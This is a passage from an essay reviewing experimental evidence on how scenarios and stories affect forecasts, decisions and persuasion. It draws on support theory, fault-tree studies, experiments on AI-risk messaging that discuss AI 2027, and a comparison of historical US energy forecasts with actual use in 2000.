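Scenario planners reply that they tell several stories so that no single one dominates. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this technique on experts, according to a summary on the economics website Econlib (2006). He had them imagine many ways Canada might or might not break up, and many possible futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

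Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens to Canada. The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not occur, though two countries are a small sample for judging accuracy. The result surprised people because Tetlock's "foxes", open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, usually forecast better than his "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory. Here the exercise did the most harm to the forecasts of foxes who specialised in the country. The hedgehogs avoided this because they dismissed the odder stories out of hand.

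Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994), offers an explanation. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of one event can get different numbers. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as against B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

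where s stands for support. Unpacking a description, by listing the particular ways in which the event could happen, tends to increase its support. Suppose "the river tops the wall" has support of 2 in a councillor's mind and "it does not" has 8. The judged chance of a flood is 2/10, or 20%. If a report then spells out a jammed gate, a sudden thaw and a week of storms, the support for a flood might rise to 4 and the judged chance to 4/12, or 33%, though the councillor has learned nothing new about the river.

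The same equation explains how probabilities can total more than 100%. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Each has support of 4 when the councillor considers it in detail, while the other two, grouped as "something else", have only 5 between them. Each outcome then gets 4/9, or 44%, and the three add up to 133%. Tetlock's experts seem to have done something similar. With a vivid picture of Quebec seceding and Alberta drifting towards the United States, they found it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

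The theory also suggests a remedy, since unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the event. If the councillor writes out how the town might stay dry, with mild winters, a repaired gate and a well-run dam, support for "it does not" might rise from 8 to 16, and the chance of a flood would return to 4/20, or 20%. Scenario authors rarely do this, because few people want to read a long account in which nothing happens.

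Forecasters can learn to use scenarios without becoming less accurate. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, by Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, reports that Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) trained people to write scenarios before forecasting world events, and that the training made their forecasts more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. A similar course by Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) had the same result. Both courses also taught people to keep their probabilities within 100%, and the 2014 course warned against predicting too much change, so these instructions may have improved accuracy as much as the scenarios did.

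The experiment by Wicke and colleagues is less informative about accuracy. In December 2015 they asked 40 students in Turkey to write scenarios of what would follow if the government banned Syrian refugees from entering. They did not ask for predictions, but the students' first scenarios contained up to 17 each, and on average 45% of these came true within six months. No other group forecast the same events by another method, so the 45% could reflect skill or easy predictions. The experiment does show how many checkable claims people put into a story when asked only to imagine one.

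### The branches left out

A set of scenarios is also a list of possibilities that somebody chose. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what such a list omits. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, to show why a car might not start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

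Other students saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. They read in the instructions that the remaining branches probably did not cover every cause. Anyone who allowed for the missing causes should have counted them all under "other".

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share due to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
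| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The last column comes from the answers of students and mechanics who saw the full tree. The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience and knew that cars have ignition systems. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing failures into "other", while the students with the same tree moved only about a sixth. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still fell far short of moving all the missing failures. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An author can therefore make a danger look smaller by leaving out some of its causes.

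Milgrom's sceptical buyer assumes the worst about anything a seller leaves out, and would have found this task easy. Real readers do not seem to be this sceptical, even when the instructions tell them that something is missing. This is more reason to worry about selective publication, because people are likely to treat the stories that reach them as nearly the full set.

The original paper, *Fault trees*, also reports that a problem seemed more important when its branch was split in two. Adding detail to the tree had only a small effect. These results suggest that a reader comparing several scenarios should notice how many share a theme. If three of a firm's four stories end in a flood, that count may influence the council more than anything in the text, though it reflects only how the firm chose to divide the possibilities.

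### Opposite endings side by side

Lifland said that he and his co-authors gave *AI 2027* a second ending partly because a single ending would have made them look too certain. It is reasonable to hope that two endings will keep readers in doubt, but experiments on paired scenarios suggest that such pairs can have other effects.

Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, reported two experiments in which people forecast product demand and the level of a stock index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Some people saw only that scenario, and others also saw its opposite. Those who saw both gave more extreme forecasts, lower for the worst case and higher for the best, and were more confident in them. The opposite scenario should have made no difference, because a story in which a supplier delivers is irrelevant to how many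 phones a company will sell if the supplier fails.

These experiments measured how good or bad people expected things to be within each story, not how likely they thought the story was. If the result carries over to long narratives, someone who reads two endings would expect the good one to be better and the bad one to be worse than if they had read each alone. The fault-tree results also suggest that a reader with two endings in mind may forget the many futures that resemble neither.

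Wicke and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Önkal, Goodwin and Gönül that found the opposite effect. Forecasts based on one scenario could move too far towards a second one when it appeared. The two findings are compatible, since people may exaggerate what each scenario implies when they take it on its own terms and still let the second one shift their overall forecast too far. In both cases the forecast depends on which scenarios the scenario writer presents together.

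### Accuracy and confidence

The clearest test of accuracy is Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal's *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts* (2019). They gave 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey graphs of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets. The researchers had invented the figures, which varied at random around a constant 125 units, so the best forecast for week 21 was always 125. One group of 23 saw only the graphs. Another 23 also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic paragraph about each product, and the remaining 22 read more strongly worded versions.

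Without scenarios, the students' forecasts missed 125 by an average of 16.9 units. They missed by 24.3 with the mild scenarios and by 23.4 with the strong ones, a difference too small to be meaningful. A standard forecasting program missed by 10.7.

The scenarios raised some forecasts and lowered others. People who read graphs give too much weight to the latest point, and the scenarios made this worse. If last week's demand was high, the students seem to have believed the optimistic scenario and ignored the other, and if it was low they seem to have done the reverse. For one phone, demand had fallen to 99 in the last week. The equation Goodwin and colleagues fitted to the answers implies a typical forecast of about 99 without scenarios and about 92 with them. A reader who has just seen a run of startling AI news may likewise find the more dramatic of two endings more convincing, although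 nobody has tested that directly.

The students also had to decide how many units of each product to make, up to 750 in total. The group without scenarios did better on both of the researchers' measures. It would have sold 665 units on average, compared with 628 and 643 for the groups that read scenarios, and would have met a slightly larger share of demand. The difference between the groups disappeared when the researchers replaced each student's forecast with the program's and left the rest of the decision unchanged, which showed that the poorer forecasts had caused the poorer decisions.

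Reading a good and a bad case also did not teach the students how uncertain the future was. Goodwin and colleagues used each student's stated confidence to work out how much variation in demand that student expected. The expected standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was about 5 units in every group, but the true figure was 12.5 units for the steadier products and 25 for the others. Only 6 of the 408 answers overestimated the variation. Even so, the students who had read scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts. A policymaker's statement that a scenario was helpful is therefore poor evidence that it improved their judgement.

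Because the figures were random, the paragraphs contained no information about week 21, and a perfect forecaster would have ignored them. The result shows that people let an irrelevant story distort their reading of the data. An important limit of the experiment is that it did not test stories containing facts missing from the data, such as the existence of a dam.

Two earlier experiments had similar results for confidence. In 1987 Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol gave people past figures along with optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios, and found that the scenarios made them more confident but no more accurate. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013) gave participants past figures and a model's forecasts, with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. They collected forecasts from individuals and from groups that had to agree.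 According to Goodwin and colleagues, scenarios made those participants more confident in the ranges they gave. Of the three experiments, then, two found that scenarios raised confidence and one found that they did not change overconfidence.

Goodwin and colleagues, however, cite research in which people who wrote their own scenarios became less overconfident. In *Can Narrative-Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, Goodwin and Wright (2025) review the field and find little evidence that scenarios reduce bias in forecasts. They suggest that the experiments may be partly responsible, because the test scenarios were very short and the forecasters had no part in writing them. The first limitation might not apply to *AI 2027*, which is long and detailed, but the second does, because nearly all of its readers had no part in writing it. Goodwin and Wright also argue that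 a scenario can make a forecast more acceptable by giving reasons for it. This is useful if the forecast is sound, but it could also lead people to accept a poor one.

### "Plausible" and "probable"

Scenario authors often protect themselves by calling a story plausible rather than probable. The distinction matters in theory, but readers may miss it. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, recruited 264 people with university degrees online and paid them £3 each for about 20 minutes' work. The participants studied diagrams of what drives Covid deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, saw a current figure for each, and then gave a high and a low value for some months ahead. One group had to give "surprising" values, another "plausible" ones and another "probable" ones.

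For house prices, the gap between the high and low values averaged £174,000 to £213,000 in the "surprising" group, depending on how complicated the diagram was, compared with £83,000 to £100,000 for "plausible" and £66,000 to £85,000 for "probable". The difference between "plausible" and "probable" only just passed a lenient statistical test, and for Covid deaths there was no reliable difference between them. "Surprising" also widened the range for Covid deaths, but those answers varied so much that a few enormous guesses probably account for much of the effect.

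Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people treat "plausible" and "probable" in much the same way, and that planners who want bold thinking should ask for surprises. The first conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, since failing to find a difference does not prove there is none, and the participants produced numbers rather than reading stories. Still, the experiment gives scenario writers a reason to doubt that the word "plausible" will keep readers from thinking a scenario is probable, whereas a stated probability is harder to misread.

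### Worse estimates, better choices

The evidence so far is about estimates, such as the height of next year's flood, and it gives a council little reason to read scenarios. But the council has to decide what to do about the wall, and for decisions, the one experiment that compared scenarios directly with forecasts favoured scenarios.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a way of managing a fishery when goals conflicted and much about the future was unknown. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many varied options, but it presented the future to some as scenarios and to others as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many futures. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention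 to the worst cases.

This can be reconciled with the earlier results. Suppose the council has three plans, with costs in millions, and the true chance of a flood is 10%.

| Plan | Cost if no flood | Cost if flood | Average cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Buy removable barriers | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Raise the wall | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Before reading any story, the councillors estimate the chance at 3%. At 3%, doing nothing costs 0.6 on average and the barriers cost 1.15, so they do nothing. A vivid scenario then raises their estimate to 30%, where doing nothing costs 6, the barriers 2.5 and the wall 4, so they buy the barriers. The true chance is 10%, so their estimate was 7 points too low before the story and is 20 points too high after it. The less accurate estimate still leads to a better decision, because barriers are the best choice for any chance between about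 7% and 60%.

If the story is vivid enough to raise the councillors' estimate to 70%, they will raise the wall at a cost of 4, as the firm that builds walls hopes, when doing nothing would have cost them 2 on average. If the true chance is 3%, doing nothing was right and even the barriers waste money. Exaggeration improves a decision only when people had underrated the danger, and only if it doesn't raise their estimate so far that they buy too much protection.

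The barriers are also the robust plan in this example. Whether or not the flood comes, they cost at most 2 more than the best plan for that outcome, while doing nothing can cost 16 more and the wall 4 more. A councillor can see this without settling on a probability, which is one way scenarios could help people who forecast badly. But the councillor has to look at both columns. Someone who thinks only about the flood will choose the wall, so the attention to worst cases that seems to have helped in the fisheries experiment could lead to overspending elsewhere. Gong and colleagues also counted a choice as robust because it performed well across the whole range of futures. Such a plan is not always the cheapest on average, and a society could not afford to insure itself against every frightening scenario.

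Floods are a good example of where the help is most needed. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains prepared for losses no greater than those from the worst flood they remembered. They had trouble picturing floods that had never occurred. A scenario can describe such a flood, and the council can then estimate its probability from the gauge readings. Tversky and Kahneman similarly thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but potentially very misleading as the main way of judging its probability.

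### What students and short tasks leave open

Many of the participants in this research were students, which is some reason to doubt the exact figures but much less reason to doubt the general finding. Professional forecasters in Istanbul, car mechanics and Tetlock's political experts all made the same kinds of mistake as the students. Among Tetlock's foxes, specialist knowledge made the mistakes worse, perhaps because it helped them imagine more possibilities.

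A bigger problem is that the tasks were so short. Goodwin's students read two paragraphs per product, and the Istanbul forecasters read a single sentence. Someone who spends an afternoon reading *AI 2027* sees arguments, charts and footnotes, which may give them better reasons to believe or doubt it. A real scenario exercise can last several days and include colleagues who object. Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge that their online task left out this discussion, which may produce much of the benefit. They also argue that no single experiment should decide the matter.

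Most of these experiments also recorded answers only soon after the story, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts for a month or survives a critical review in a newspaper. The students who managed imaginary phone factories had no money at risk and never learned how their decisions turned out, whereas an official may face both consequences and opponents. None of the experiments varied who had written the scenario or what the writer stood to gain, although an advocate's readers have to judge the writer as well as the story.

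## Experiments on persuasion by stories and by interested sources

Persuasion researchers have studied what people want done after hearing a story and how they respond to a source that has something to gain. Most of the experiments concern health, prejudice or money, but since 2024 several teams have tested messages about AI.

### How a story gets past objections

Someone who reads the flood firm's technical report can object that the gauge is old, that the wall held in a worse winter, or that the firm has an interest in selling walls. In the story, the same reader follows a family up the stairs as the water comes in and wants to know whether they get out. Psychologists call this absorption narrative transportation. In theory, people look for counter-arguments when they notice an attempt to persuade them, and an absorbed reader is less likely to notice. *The persuasive effects of narrative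 entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) describes two more advantages that theorists have claimed for stories: people choose to watch dramas whose message they would otherwise avoid, and they may imitate characters who do well.

Readers discount an interested author partly by raising objections, so if the theory is right, a story helps an advocate more than it helps a writer whom readers already trust. This is hard to test because researchers can choose which story people read but not how absorbed they become in it. People who say a story absorbed them may have agreed with it before they started.

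Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it, and of 0.19 for attitudes. If answers follow a bell curve and the groups are of equal size, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 65% of people who got the story have attitudes closer to its view than the typical person who did not. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. They report no consistent difference in effect between factual and fictional stories.

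Other estimates are lower. Rahmani and colleagues pooled 77 experiments on films, television and radio, with 24,380 participants. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, a story moved people by 0.24 standard deviations, or about 59% on the same scale. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which covers 25 studies, gives a correlation of 0.063, or about 55%. In those studies, audio and video stories had a significant effect and printed ones did not. *AI 2027* is mostly text, so the larger figures from film and radio may overstate its effect on readers.

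Effects also seem to shrink outside the laboratory. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations in laboratory experiments and 0.11 in field experiments, though the field estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Laboratory volunteers have to sit through a film that people at home could turn off. Dramas made to change minds had almost the same effect as dramas made only to entertain, although the two kinds covered different subjects.

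### Stories compared with reports

A council that turns down the story will probably read a report instead, so the more useful comparison is between a story and a plain account of the same facts. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 such comparisons. For attitudes, their best estimate favoured stories by 0.44 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from −0.54 to 1.43, so the true effect could favour either format. Another meta-analysis, also of 14 studies, found that stories had more influence on attitudes and intentions, both immediately and after a delay, but not on beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a review of health research, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. The review's explanation is that beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on reasoning, and intentions more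 on feeling.

These reviews differ in their findings on attitudes, but none shows that a story changes beliefs more than a factual account does. On this evidence, the flood story might make a councillor keener to act but change their beliefs about the river no more than a good report would. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract a larger audience. Lifland gave a similar reason for writing *AI 2027* as a story.

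### When the author declares an interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effects of disclosing an adviser's financial interest. Their experiment resembled the cheap-talk model of the engineer and the flood wall. Estimators guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accuracy. Each had an adviser, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Estimators who were told of this interest did not discount the advice enough, and advisers exaggerated more when they knew the estimators had been told.

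Disclosure can then leave people worse off, as an invented example shows. Suppose the jar holds $20. With the interest hidden, the adviser says $24 and the estimator takes off $1, arriving at $23. With the interest disclosed, the adviser says $30 and the estimator takes off $4, arriving at $26. The estimator discounts the advice more after disclosure, but the final estimate is $6 too high instead of $3.

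Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate because they have warned the other person, or they may raise their figure to offset the discount they expect that person to apply. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports the same team's further experiments on both motives.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, draws on earlier research to explain why people discount biased advice too little. Most people think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, so they make little allowance for an adviser who is sincere but biased. Patients who accept that doctors in general have conflicts seldom suspect their own doctor. A frank disclosure can even make the adviser seem more trustworthy.

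People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In one experiment that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. People with higher numbers tended to guess later years. A reader who thinks the title *AI 2027* exaggerates may still start from 2027 and adjust too little, though nobody seems to have tested this.

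Other experimenters have found that disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three such papers. In one, by Koch and Schmidt, disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised got feedback. In another, by Church and Kuang, disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect, because the advisers knew the true value within a narrow range and many named a figure outside it. Most biased doctors believe their own advice, and nobody can show that they knew better. Cain co-wrote the experiments that these papers challenge, so he had a stake in the argument, but anyone can check the objection against the designs.

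Scenario authors fall between these two designs. They are usually sincere, and nobody can yet show that a claim about 2035 is wrong, much as in Cain's experiments. Claims about next year are closer to Koch and Schmidt's, since readers will soon see the result and can remember who was wrong. Competition may also help. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy's report of a similar experiment with coin jars, suggests that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

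Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people felt pressure to follow the advice because refusing would look like an accusation. Cain and Banker also describe this problem. The pressure eased when people could decline in private. Someone reading a scenario at home can disagree without offending anyone, but an official whom the author briefs in person may find that harder.

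### Forgetting the source, and remembering a miss

A councillor might properly discount the flood story when they hear it and still come to believe it later. Six months on, they may remember the water coming over the wall but forget that the story came from a firm that sells flood walls. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. The message gains influence over time because the reason for doubting it fades faster than the message does. This can happen only if the story made an impression at first. To detect it, researchers have to question people at least twice and compare those who had a reason to doubt the source with those who had none.

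Ordinary persuasion usually weakens with time. Across Rahmani and colleagues' experiments, the average effect was 0.27 standard deviations straight after the story and 0.20 more than a day later. The two averages come from different experiments, but almost all the studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects also found a decline. Some effects lasted more than a year. These averages do not show whether readers keep allowing for the author's vested interest for as long as the story influences them.

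An author's credibility also depends on how earlier forecasts turned out, but readers do not judge those forecasts as a statistician would. In two experiments, 859 American and Canadian adults imagined following a financial adviser's forecast about a stock. Some read that a large rise was "unlikely", and others that it had about a 20% or 25% chance. The adviser who had given a number kept more credibility when the stock rose after all, but the one who had said "unlikely" got more credit when it did not. When the forecast was "likely" or a 70% to 75% chance, it made no difference whether the adviser used words or numbers.

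The participants seem to have treated "unlikely" as advice not to buy, and judged the adviser by whether that advice would have made them money. Once the researchers accounted for this, the stated probability mattered little. An author who gives a dramatic scenario a 20% chance may therefore lose less trust if it doesn't happen than one who leaves readers to infer a prediction. But the public may also judge both authors on a single outcome, which is little evidence of how well calibrated they are.

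### Warnings about AI

The largest experiments on AI warnings test the complaint that advocates' talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short summaries about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

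The catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, readers of those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such decrease. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them.

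The paper's title is a little stronger than these figures justify, because they show only that there was no consistent distraction. People could also rate both dangers as serious, while a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose between them. Critics who worry about distraction are often thinking of legislators, funders and newspapers.

Readers may not care much about the date of a predicted breakthrough. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults a short text about AI that could replace workers in many professions. Different versions dated its arrival to 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. Only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it seemed more believable. The date did not meaningfully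 change support for retraining or a basic income. These results give little reason to assume that the "2027" in a title does much to change what people want from government.

Longer warnings can change some opinions within an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people a packet of published articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The study was inconclusive on whether their fear of losing control of AI changed. The finding on safety testing is weaker than the one on society because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after. In the main experiment, 718 other people read neutral articles, and describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues conclude that substance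 may matter more than style.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a larger shift. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Attendees were asked to estimate the risk that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered the surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

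Soares measured the effect of his own talk on people who had chosen to attend it, with no control group. Half of the approximately 180 people in the room are missing from the comparison. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Audience members also became more confident in their estimates, which is concerning if they had heard mostly one side.

Counterarguments may make a large difference to how persuasive an argument is. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a casual poll in which about 570 Americans each read one short argument about AI risk. In the first round, when counterarguments appeared below the argument, 21 people lowered their estimate of the danger and 7 raised it. In the main round, without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. People were not randomly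 assigned to the two rounds, and the answers were noisy. Participants found a dummy argument, that AI might contribute a great deal to music, about as compelling as the real ones.

Advocates also run tests to find out which messages work. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* presents a study led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people read short accounts of AI harms. Every account raised concern, and those with a single identifiable victim raised it more than those with statistics. The most compelling was a fictional story, set in the future, about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026),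 based on focus groups, recommends starting with current problems, then moving to emerging ones, such as an AI model escaping its test environment, and ending with catastrophes.

The last of these relies on focus groups, which have no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of what persuades the public but good evidence of how campaigners choose their material. They keep the version that raises the most concern, but testing for concern does not show which version is most accurate. This is a form of selective publication, applied to individual sentences and examples.

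### Whole scenarios tested on readers

Two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) come closer to testing a scenario, though neither is about AI. Both used an AI system the team built to help people write a story about their own life in a possible future. The first, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding, and the participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, some participants used the system to write about something unrelated, and others read a fixed story on the subject, which in the satellite experiment was a scenario from a NATO workshop.

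The differences in the table are measured in standard deviations. "Closeness" is how near the risk felt to the participant's own life, and "support" is support for policies to deal with it. The researchers did not report a figure for the fixed stories, but subtracting the first row from the second gives a rough one.

| Comparison | Closeness, science | Closeness, satellites | Support, science | Support, satellites |
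|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal story against fixed story | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Personal story against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Fixed story against unrelated writing | 0.44 | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.13 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to published scenarios, which are the same for every reader. The fixed stories made the risks feel closer by about half a standard deviation but hardly changed support for policy. Personalized stories did better, at least on satellites. If AI can write a separate scenario for each voter or official, the modest effects of printed stories may underestimate what advocates will be able to do.

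Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked how absorbed people had been. Personal stories seemed to change attitudes mainly by making the issue feel relevant, with absorption adding little of its own. This is only suggestive evidence against giving transportation the central role, because the researchers did not randomly assign either factor.

The closest thing to a test of a branching scenario is an experiment on climate change. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed 1,654 American parents two versions of 2050, one in which the public had supported climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. Some parents read about both futures in a formal report, while others read letters that an AI system had written in the voice of either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child as an adult.

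The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050. They did not detectably change donations to a tree-planting charity or support for climate policy. The differences in policy support between the letters and the report were at most 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The letter from the parent's own child worked no better than the stranger's.

Compared with the report, the letters did make the good future seem better to parents and the bad one worse, much as paired scenarios did in Goodwin's forecasting experiments. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. If this carries over to AI, a hopeful second ending could make readers want that future more but expect it less. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so another team should repeat it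 before anyone relies on it.

The researchers also analysed only parents who had opened both futures, which excluded nearly a third of the otherwise eligible participants. That left 659 readers of the report but only 515 and 480 readers of the letters. Parents who finished the letters may have differed from those who finished the report, and this could hide an effect or create one.

### Officials

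No published trial appears to have compared policymakers given a long branching scenario with colleagues given something else to read. Researchers have surveyed officials about their opinions, as in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023. Such surveys cannot show how reading a scenario would affect those opinions.

Results from the public suggest that a story's effect on an official would depend on how much the official already knew. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment on science funding, personal stories raised support among people who knew little about the subject and had almost no effect on the rest. Kestin and Soares saw a similar pattern in their audience. A new legislator might therefore react to *AI 2027* more strongly than a specialist on the legislature's technology committee. But in the satellite experiment,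 better-informed people changed their minds too, and Tetlock's exercise distorted the forecasts of open-minded specialists most. His experts had imagined the futures themselves, however, which is closer to playing a role in a tabletop exercise than to reading a finished story.

A trial with officials would be practical. An organisation that runs scenario exercises could randomly assign half the officials who sign up to a later date, then ask everyone the same questions before that half takes part. Asking again six months later would show whether any change had lasted and whether the officials still remembered who wrote the scenario.

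## Forecast errors compared by author and funder

People tend to discount claims by authors with a stake in the outcome too little, but how much they should discount them is less clear. If firms that sell flood walls had always forecast water levels 30 centimetres too high, the council could subtract 30 centimetres. Measuring such an error requires many forecasts, a known outcome for each, and a record of who wrote them. Energy forecasts and government budget forecasts come close to meeting these conditions. The comparable record for AI is much smaller.

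### American energy use in 2000

Forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s often ended their projections in 2000 because it is a round number. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, compared some of these projections with the 103 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules) of energy that the United States used in 2000.

| Forecast for 2000 | Exajoules | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute, 1963 | 141 | 37% too high |
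| Last government forecast before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 | 95% too high |
| Revised forecast by one of its authors, 1975 | 172 | 67% too high |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, economists, 1979 | 168 | 63% too high |
| Amory Lovins, campaigner, 1970s | about 103 | almost none |

Lovins argued that the country could use far less energy than others expected and get much of it from renewable sources. He was right about the total, but his scenario had energy use falling by 2000, when it had risen from 87 exajoules in 1990. It also included no nuclear power and had renewables supplying 26% of energy, when they actually supplied 7%. The shares that Craig and colleagues print do not add up to 100%, so the exact figures are doubtful, but Lovins clearly expected a much faster shift to renewables than occurred.

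Resources for the Future was also partly lucky. In its 1963 study, it assumed growth that was too slow for the 1960s and too fast for the years after the 1973 oil embargo. These errors roughly cancelled out, so its forecast for 1980 was about right.

Some official forecasts served a political or commercial purpose. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, the government's nuclear agency, published a forecast of electricity demand that Craig and colleagues describe as "designed to sell nuclear power plants". Orders for new plants had vanished by the 1980s. In 1973 President Nixon's administration published a graph in which oil imports fell to zero by 1980. The graph had little or no analysis behind it, and imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

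Authors' and funders' interests don't explain all the errors in the table. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to the real ones, but their forecast was still 63% too high. Many forecasters expected energy use to keep growing in step with the economy, as it had for decades, but it stopped doing so after the embargo. Hans Landsberg, who led the 1963 study, looked back on it twenty years later and wrote that "one is a captive of the time of writing or calculating".

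An official body could avoid that mistake by using a different method. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, and correctly concluded that demand for electricity would grow more slowly. Lovins also started from engineering calculations of how efficiently people could use energy. His method may therefore explain more of his advantage over the government than his aims do, although someone who wanted the country to use less energy had more reason to try that method.

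Expert opinion did not help identify the best forecast. In a survey that Craig and colleagues describe, nearly 200 energy specialists graded well-known studies from A to E. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins an E for quality, while those who favoured conservation and renewables gave him an A−. Craig worked for the Sierra Club, an environmental group, which may have influenced the choice of examples in the review, though readers can still check the totals.

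### Solar power

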